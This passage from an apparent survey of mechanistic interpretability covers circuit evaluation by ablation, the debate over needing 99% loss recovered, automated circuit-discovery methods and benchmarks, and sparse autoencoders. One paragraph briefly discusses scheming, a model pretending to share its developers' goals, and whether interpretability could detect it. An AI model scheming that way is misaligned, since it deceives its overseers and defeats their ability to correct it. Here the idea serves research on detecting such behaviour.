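Li and Janson argue that good circuits look bad when the rest of the model is replaced with mean or resampled values, as is usual. They searched for circuits with 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task. When they replaced everything else with the least harmful constants, the best circuit's predictions diverged from the model's by 62% less than with means and 88% less than with resampling. By this test, the original hand-built circuit was fairly close to the best possible for its size, since a search found one that did 29% better. With means or resampling, searches found smaller circuits that did 84–85% better.

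Li and Janson choose the constants to make each circuit perform as well as possible, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting. Their score shows how well a circuit can perform with a favourable background, but not whether the explanation has correctly identified everything the model uses. It also doesn't establish that careful human analysis had already found nearly the best circuit.

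More recent work hasn't settled on a single procedure:

- *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, tested its circuits with activations from paired prompts. When it switched to means, circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. Circuits seemed more sensitive to the choice when the test removed more of the network, which is a problem for very small circuits in particular.
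- *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used means because just one of causal scrubbing's conditions had proved much harder to satisfy. Patching in activations from another input was easier to score well on, but led to unsatisfying circuits. The paper presents full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros and then repeated its main experiments with means, a sensible precaution when no replacement is clearly right.

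The induction-head revisions are better evidence about Redwood's scores than any of these general arguments. The team kept the same replacement method and baseline, and the score rose from 35% to 86% as they revised the explanation to include more information that the model appeared to use. So most of the missing 65 points can't be an unavoidable effect of resampling. Some of the rise came from making fewer claims, since letting more real information through is unlikely to lower the score. But the extra information wouldn't have raised the score if the original explanation had been right.

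### The argument for 99%

Even a fair test doesn't establish how high the score needs to be. In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued that ambitious purposes require a score close to 100%.

Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's reduction in loss, measured from a model whose outputs are replaced by their means. Both models can predict basic grammar and common phrases, which removes a great deal of loss. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover a high percentage of the loss without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. If the dangers of advanced AI come from abilities that earlier models lack, such an explanation would leave those abilities out.

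Greenblatt estimated how much loss an explanation must recover by asking how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the explanation. On his scale, 0% is the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or of token pairs. He estimated that GPT-4's performance would drop to that of GPT-3.5 if an explanation recovered less than about 98% on web text, though he called this a ballpark figure that he should double-check. Explaining the important parts of GPT-4 would naively require recovering about 99%.

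An explanation that recovered 90% of the loss might then consist entirely of things that pose no safety concern. Greenblatt accepted that it might also capture a lot that is specific to GPT-4, but he objected that nobody could tell from the score whether it did.

Nanda asked about measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same quantity, so they would still have to decide what share is enough. He was right, but rescaling would make a poor explanation easier to recognize, because one no better than GPT-2 would score 0% rather than a percentage that sounds impressive.

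### Converting recovered loss into compute

A published scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, makes it possible to check Greenblatt's estimate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to several hundred models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and with the best balance between N and D for a total of C operations, the formula becomes

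loss ≈ 1.69 + 814 × (C/6)^−0.154

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, this gives a loss of 1.845. The conversion also needs a starting loss. The table assumes rough values of 7.5 nats for a predictor that uses only how common each token is, and 5 nats for one that also uses the previous token. The true values depend on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

| Loss recovered | Equivalent compute, starting at 7.5 nats | Equivalent compute, starting at 5 nats |
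|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 79% | 88% |
| 99% | 13% | 30% |
| 98% | 2.8% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.005% | 0.07% |

In the row for 99% recovered from a starting loss of 7.5 nats, the unrecovered loss is 1% of (7.5 − 1.845), or 0.057 nats. Adding this to 1.845 gives the explanation's loss, 1.902 nats. A model trained with about an eighth of the compute would have the same loss.

A model with a tenth of the compute recovers 98.8% of the large model's loss on the first scale and 97.9% on the second. OpenAI didn't publish the compute for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but if they differed by roughly a factor of ten, Greenblatt's estimated threshold of 98–99% is about right.

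Shlegeris's claim about GPT-2 small does too. For 124 million parameters and an assumed 10 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 3.06, which is 78% or 61% of the way to the large model's loss. GPT-2 small would have used less than a millionth of the large model's compute.

The earlier circuit, which scored 93.7%, also does poorly. A model with a loss of 2.6 needs about 180 times less compute than one with a loss of 2.1 and would have about a tenth as many parameters.

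The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models much smaller than the one in the example. Also, at 10²⁵ operations the formula puts the loss only 0.155 nats above the constant 1.69, so a small error in that constant would change the results considerably. The general pattern comes from diminishing returns. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes less loss, so the part of the loss that distinguishes the best models becomes a smaller share of the total.

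An explanation of a large model might have the same loss as a small model and still preserve much of the large model's knowledge. This is because a few very confident mistakes can dominate the loss, as in the bracket test. Compute equivalents, which researchers later also calculated for sparse autoencoders, can therefore underestimate how much an explanation preserves.

The argument also applies most directly to an explanation of a whole model on ordinary text. Redwood's induction scores concerned only two heads and 0.053 nats of loss, so treating 86% as a compute equivalent would make no sense. For single components, Greenblatt suggested that he would be very impressed if someone could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium well enough that replacing all of them with such explanations would leave a model as good as GPT-2 small.

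### Nanda's replies

Nanda found the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compelling, but he still didn't think interpretability needed to explain 99%. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in strange ways, which would make reaching 99% extraordinary, so he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that it was necessary.

He argued first that the difference between models may be concentrated in certain abilities. GPT-4 probably gets some crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better at everything, and an explanation would need to cover those things. He cited some evidence for this from much smaller models, but called the claim about GPT-4 more speculative.

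An invented example shows the limits of this approach. Suppose a large model beats a small one on only 2% of tokens, where its loss is 1 nat instead of 4. Its average advantage is 0.06 nats, close to what the scaling law gives for ten times the compute. Suppose also that two explanations of the large model each leave 0.06 nats unrecovered. The first loses the whole advantage on those tokens and matches the large model elsewhere. The second keeps the advantage but loses 0.06 nats on spelling and punctuation. Both have the same overall score, but only the second captures what makes the large model better.

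So an explanation that scores below 98% doesn't necessarily miss the important abilities, and Greenblatt hadn't claimed that it did. But even given Nanda's point, the overall score can't show whether an explanation captures those abilities. This is a reason to test explanations on the tokens or tasks where the large model is clearly better, and to set 0% at the small model's performance. In the example, the first explanation would then score 0% and the second 100%.

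Shlegeris proposed that Nanda's students choose a task on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, and find an explanation that closes 80% of the gap. Nanda suggested using difficult multiple-choice questions and finding a circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage. Shlegeris objected that a circuit wouldn't be enough without an account of what its parts do. He and Greenblatt both expected the project to fail, and Greenblatt thought it would be far harder than anything interpretability had achieved. Nanda was "not super optimistic" either, partly because factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLP layers.

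Arthur Conmy, who helped develop the circuit-finding method ACDC, argued in the comments that an explanation's performance on all web text is irrelevant if researchers are judging it on a narrow task. Greenblatt agreed that it would be interesting to explain 80% of GPT-4's performance on a task where GPT-3.5 does half as well. But he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because success at a task like programming can depend on many things going right at once.

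Nanda's other main reply was that ablations push models away from their normal inputs. Replacing an output with its mean can disrupt LayerNorm. Resampling can insert information that doesn't fit the context, or break up a pair of heads that normally cancel each other out. Lost performance might therefore come from these side effects of ablation rather than from a different algorithm in the unexplained part. He agreed that a hidden algorithm would be very bad.

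Shlegeris saw no reason to assume that the explanation itself wasn't wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was more accommodating and was willing, in principle, to let researchers retrain the rest of the model around an explanation, or fit a simple linear correction on top of it, to remove the damage caused only by the test. This would fix some of the overconfident mistakes in the bracket test. However, too much retraining would let the model relearn the missing parts, so the score would no longer measure the explanation.

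The evidence on ablation partly supports Nanda. Self-repair, LayerNorm and the choice of replacement all affect scores for reasons that have little to do with whether an explanation is true. But they can raise a score as well as lower it, and nobody has shown that they account for most of the unrecovered loss. The problem is severe at a threshold of 99%, because an error of one percentage point in the test is as large as the whole difference that is supposed to separate one generation of models from the next.

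### Uses for a partial explanation

Nanda also thought that explaining an important part of a model, or the gist of how it does something, could be useful. The sceptics asked why recovering half the loss, for example, should count as a success. When Nanda cited an attention head that suppresses copying as the best example of an explanation on ordinary text, Shlegeris replied that safety might require "many nines of reliability", not just better than 50%.

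Their positions were closer than this exchange suggests, since how much loss must be recovered depends on the purpose. Nanda conceded that one ambitious plan, listing every feature in a model to prove that none is deceptive, would probably require recovering something like 99.9% of the loss. Greenblatt doubted that even 100% would be enough to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. A complete explanation might be a huge program whose lines all make sense but interact in ways nobody could foresee. Even if interpretability went well, he didn't expect its evidence to reduce the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. Finding evidence that a model is scheming could be much easier, because one convincing example would be enough.

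Greenblatt listed several ways interpretability might help without explaining 99%, each with a reservation. Researchers could concentrate on the components relevant to safety, but might not be able to understand those without understanding the rest. They could try to rule out particular kinds of behaviour from a partial picture, but the behaviour might come from the part they hadn't explained. Less ambitious uses might require far less understanding, but then it wasn't clear why researchers should start from the smallest parts of the network instead of using simpler methods.

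Commenters also disagreed about whether 99% is achievable. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considered it a reasonable everyday standard and thought researchers should keep studying whatever remained unexplained until they reached it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that reaching 99% with existing methods means adding components until the circuit includes a large fraction of the model and is no longer a simple description. Shah guessed that models really are that messy, whereas Wentworth thought the methods were still primitive.

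Shah remained optimistic about interpretability anyway, because he wasn't convinced that practical benefits require 99%. When a reader asked about detecting lies 99% of the time, Greenblatt similarly explained that his 99% referred to the loss recovered by a human-understandable explanation. A practical task might need a much higher or lower success rate.

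## 2023–2026: Automated search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by working backwards from the model's output. They ran a series of patching experiments, which replace an activation with its value on a different prompt, and used their own judgment to decide which heads to follow. From 2023, several groups wrote algorithms to automate this search.

Researchers gave scale as their reason for automating the search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) called manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. Later researchers mostly wanted an algorithm that was faster or more accurate than the previous one. None of these papers cites Redwood's low scores as a reason, although four of the five researchers on the first paper did part of the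 work at Redwood, and one of those four, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had helped to develop causal scrubbing. Their paper cites causal scrubbing as a way of testing hypotheses and for its argument in favour of resampling, but doesn't mention how badly the tested explanations did.

### Testing every connection

Conmy and colleagues divide the search for a circuit into three steps. First, a researcher chooses a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. Second, the researcher decides how finely to split the model, for example into heads and MLP layers. Third, the researcher runs a long series of patching experiments to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't depend on. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step.

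ACDC needs prompts in pairs. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. The partner prompt has a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost nothing. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph. In GPT-2 small this has about 32,000 connections, or edges, between components.
2. Begin at the output and take one incoming edge. Replace what it carries with what it carries on the partner prompt.
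3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good, so that it carries the partner's activation from then on. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every other edge into that component, then move to earlier components until the search reaches the input.

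The edges that survive form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller one. On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five of that circuit's component types.

On three of five tasks with known circuits, ACDC separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than two older pruning methods did. But its results were sensitive to the activations it inserted. Two of the tasks used tiny transformers compiled from a known program. ACDC did poorly on both when it inserted activations from partner inputs, but recovered both circuits exactly when it inserted zeros. This fits Miller and colleagues' argument that the replacement partly defines the task.

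ACDC also tended to miss the negative heads in the indirect-object circuit, which lower the score of the right name. It never found them when it used the logit difference as its measure, because removing such a head improves that difference. When it used the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

Another weakness of ACDC is that its result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, the case that the completeness criterion was meant to catch. Removing the first route changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. The second route is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order affected the result. Small losses can also build up, since a thousand removals that each raise the divergence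 by 0.001 raise it by 1 in total.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge. In a later comparison on GPT-2 small, it took more than five hours to process 200 prompts, and a model with 13 billion parameters has over 100 times as many edges.

A shortcut came from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic. Training software can already compute gradients, which give the rate at which the loss L changes when an activation e moves slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the distance that patching would move the activation gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

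change in L ≈ (e on the partner prompt − e on the real prompt) · ∂L/∂e

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge, so scoring all the model's edges on a pair of prompts takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges and kept those with the largest absolute scores. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

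However, EAP was a poor estimate of patching. On a task about completing Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. It is odd that EAP still beat a method that uses actual patching, but this may be partly because both were judged against circuits found by people. Syed and colleagues pointed out that those circuits are imperfect, and that this test can't be used on a behaviour that people haven't yet explained.

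The estimate fails badly where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose an activation of 6 passes through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, which gives 0.998. On the partner prompt the activation is −2 and the function gives 0.119, so patching lowers the output by 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02, and the edge looks irrelevant.

The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model runs normally, so every gradient is zero and so is every score. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to overlook important components, and proposed a fix. In 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposed a second-order correction.

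The most widely used remedy has been to take the gradient at several points. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blended the embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and averaged the gradients:

score = (z′ − z) · (1/5) Σ ∂L/∂v, with the gradient taken at each of the five blends

Here z is the output of the component where the edge starts, z′ is its output on the partner prompt, and v is the input of the component where the edge ends. They named the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter. If the activation in the sigmoid example moves from −2 to 6 in five equal steps, the average slope is 0.097 and the estimated drop is 0.78, close to the true 0.88.

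Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. The methods differed most on two tasks that nobody had used for circuits before. In one, the model had to follow a phrase like "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges, largely because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low. In the other, the model had to name the category a word belongs to. By 2,000 edges, one version of EAP-IG had reached full performance, while EAP was only halfway there.

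EAP-IG didn't do better in every test. On the indirect-object task, measured by logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while exact patching soon passed 80%. EAP-IG also didn't consistently estimate the effects of patching with less error. It seems to do better because it picks out the few most important edges more reliably.

Hanna and colleagues also found that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. The circuits for naming a category and for naming the country of a capital city shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Some edges matter far more than others, so a circuit can closely match a published one and still lack an essential edge.

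### Learning which connections to keep

A score for each edge says little about how edges work together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead chose all the edges together. They gave each edge a dial z between 0 and 1 and set what it carries to

z × (activation on the real prompt) + (1 − z) × (activation on the partner prompt)

Researchers froze the model's weights and trained only the dials. The training objective kept the predictions close to the full model's and pushed most dials towards zero. Rounding each dial to 0 or 1 then gave the circuit.

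The table compares the three methods on the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit leaves out 96.6% of the edges, and each run used one GPU.

| Method | Divergence from the model, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

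Guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning's circuits did better than chance. Edge Pruning could also match ACDC's faithfulness with about 2.65 times fewer edges. The methods were much closer on the simpler, single-template version of the task that earlier papers had used, so the early successes of ACDC and EAP were partly due to easy tests.

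Bhaskar and colleagues then moved to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges, and asked it to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. When the prompt gave an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

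These circuits are very small for such a large model, but the first gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts and the second on 91.25%. Each circuit's accuracy is closer to the model's than those rates of agreement would suggest because some of the disagreements cancel out, as they did for the hand-built indirect-object circuit.

### The 2025 benchmark

Because each paper used its own tests, it was hard to tell which method was best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A private test set guards against tuning to the public data. For the indirect-object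 task, it contains names and objects that don't occur in the public set.

The benchmark judges methods rather than single circuits. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The faithfulness f of each circuit is measured on the usual scale from the fully ablated model (0) to the full model (1). Mueller and colleagues plot f against size and take two areas:

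- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and the measure favours components that help the model get the answer right.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and a circuit loses marks for being better than the model as well as for being worse.

They introduced two measures because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both aims. The difference is large in practice. On the indirect-object task in a Gemma model, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits preferred the right name on average about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding components that help with a task, but they misrepresent how the whole model behaves.

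EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. These are some of the distances, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B), indirect objects | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B), multiple choice | Llama 3.1 (8B), harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
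| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Exact patching measures the effect that the gradient methods estimate, but it did worse than they did on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow. They also noted that it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once. In an artificial model whose true circuit they knew, exact patching scored 0.28 at picking out the right edges, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best method scored 0.81.

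A distance as low as 0.03 doesn't guarantee that a method can find a circuit small enough to understand, because each range of circuit sizes counts toward the area in proportion to the share of edges it spans. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, and everything with 5% or more. Its distance would be only about 0.035, but 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 650, already a lot for a person to explain.

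Later in 2025, a competition based on the benchmark drew eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the scores from several gradient methods and a learned mask. Its performance ratio for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept changing between helpful and harmful. It got some of the best (lowest) distances, but its lead over the best existing method was usually 0.01 or zero. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, it did worse than plain EAP, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

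*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness picks out the right circuit from those that a search finds. It ran each search method from 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size. The circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse on held-out behaviour in 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for a method that learns masks. Faithfulness is therefore usually a sound guide, but in roughly one comparison in five, a researcher who relies on it will discard the circuit that does better on held-out behaviour.

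Nearly all of this evidence also comes from a short list of familiar tasks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, attributes this to the difficulty of building suitable pairs of prompts from ordinary data. With automated search, experimenters no longer had to guess which components mattered, but a person still has to decide how the two prompts in each pair should differ.

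### Comparisons with chance

A search through millions of possible circuits may find one that works by luck. Shi and colleagues compared published circuits with circuits built from random paths through the model. This test was weaker than their strict tests, which the indirect-object circuit had failed. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for comparing years both passed it easily. Each reproduced the model significantly better than the random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

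But these two circuits contained many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness. The early evaluations of ACDC and EAP had used the same circuits as the right answer, so an algorithm would have scored lower for correctly leaving out a useless edge.

An analysis can also find structure by chance in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. A simple classifier using the model's activations on 300 sentences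 from film reviews could still tell positive from negative to some extent.

The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network. Conmy and colleagues had already tried a version of this on the induction task. All their methods reproduced trained networks much better than randomised, or "reset", ones. But the two older pruning methods could also find circuits that imitated a reset network when they replaced activations with zeros. ACDC seemed less prone to this, though the evidence comes from a single task.

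*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better statistics can remove many such false positives. A harder problem, it says, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and more data of the same kind won't help to choose between them. For circuits, the paper traces this to overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. It suggests more targeted interventions, which might tell the pathways apart.

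### Different circuits that fit equally well

Edge Pruning can find different circuits for the same task when it starts from different random values. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it 12 times on each of three tasks. The circuits were almost equally small and faithful, but two runs shared only 50–70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of their circuits. If the circuits are the same size, each shares between two thirds and four fifths of its edges with the other. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that EAP-IG's circuits also change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts without changing the task.

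In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on simple logical functions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network in causal tests.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The intuition is that a model has so many possible circuits that some are bound to add up to nearly the same output. In GPT-2 small, for example, there are more than 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 of the 32,491 edges, and each choice sums a different set of contributions to the output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, nearly equal sums give the same prediction. The proof doesn't show how often a search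 would find such circuits or whether they would still work on new prompts.

The best evidence for pretrained language models is more mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of neurons within the small groups that a typical demonstration would report, using models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The margin argument alone might suggest the opposite, although it concerns large sets of edges rather than a few neurons. If the pattern holds more widely, circuits are most ambiguous on the prompts a model is most likely to get wrong.

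How much this matters depends on whether the alternative circuits perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed, varied the inputs and found circuits that looked different but performed the same computation, which suggests that a researcher could study any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so a different but equally defensible analysis would have led to a different explanation. Both findings can be true, for different tasks. In either case, one faithful circuit from one run of one algorithm is weak evidence that the model works only that way.

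### From a circuit to an explanation

Even a unique and perfectly faithful circuit would be only part of an explanation, because search algorithms list components and connections without explaining what each part computes. Both sides of the 2023 dialogue accepted this limit. Conmy and colleagues also acknowledged it, and left researchers to interpret each component.

Automated search reduced CodeLlama's 3.87 million edges to a circuit of just over 1,000, but Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of it. They picked out two connected heads. One attends from "and" or "or" to the value just before it, and the other attends from the value after the operator back to the operator. Together the two heads may work out the value of the expression. The same pattern appeared when the first value was itself a long expression in brackets, so the researchers conjectured that the model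 predicts the value of the bracketed expression and checks it later, but they didn't test this.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal reason why faithfulness can't fill this gap. It defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays close to the circuit's. By that definition, every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. A circuit also has different valid interpretations at different levels of detail, so someone has to choose the level that makes an explanation informative.

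Researchers have also tried using AI agents to write explanations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) applied an agent to single features and neurons instead of circuits. The agent proposes competing explanations, writes prompts that should distinguish between them, and revises the explanations based on the results. This produced better descriptions than asking a model once for a label. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines whether agents can help explain circuits.

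Agents could test far more hypotheses than Redwood's team could by hand. But the main difficulty in 2022 was that plausible explanations failed careful tests, and an agent's explanations would have to pass the same tests. Success on the standard tasks would be hard to judge, because an agent's training data may include the published indirect-object circuit, which the agent could repeat without finding it independently.

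## 2023–2026: Sparse features and circuits built from them

The 2022 explanations described what attention heads do, and automated search returned circuits made of heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. One possible reason for the disappointing scores is that these are the wrong units. If a head or a neuron does several unrelated jobs, any short description of it will leave something out, however carefully researchers test it.

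*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The team suspected that superposition was the cause. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work when few concepts are present at once, because the pattern of activity then usually reveals which ones they are.

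Heads can have the same problem. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had described as helping to measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 ("1" and "776") and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability".

In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda suggested that models might look messy only because of superposition, and that good sparse autoencoders could make them clearer. Shlegeris replied that this position was coherent but needed "a totally different justification" from the claim that existing results looked promising. He was right, because explanations based on heads could have failed whether or not better units exist. Nanda added that he would be pretty surprised if an autoencoder reached the precision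 that Shlegeris and Greenblatt wanted.

Bricken and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, training models without superposition, but gave up. They illustrate the difficulty with a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each always followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings even where there is no superposition. The team decided to leave the model as it was and decompose its activations afterwards.

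### A dictionary for activations

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations. If x is the list of neuron activations at one token, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for every feature and then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion:

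f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. A higher λ gives shorter but less accurate descriptions.

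Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), web requests have (0, 1) and Arabic script has (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both Korean and Arabic, and the second to both web requests and Arabic. On an Arabic token, the two activations are 3 and 4. With λ set to 1 and b to zero, three possible descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
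|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean 3, web requests 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Arabic 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Arabic 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours the single correct concept but makes its strength slightly too low. The leftover (0.3, 0.4) is the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) removed the bias towards low strengths by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

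Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic.

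Larger dictionaries split features into more specific ones. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text, a feature they would hardly have thought to look for. The example also shows that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary, so there is no single list to find.

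### Loss recovered as a score for dictionaries

To measure how much an autoencoder captures, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and run the rest of the model. They calculate loss recovered relative to a baseline in which zeros replace the activations. By this measure, Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

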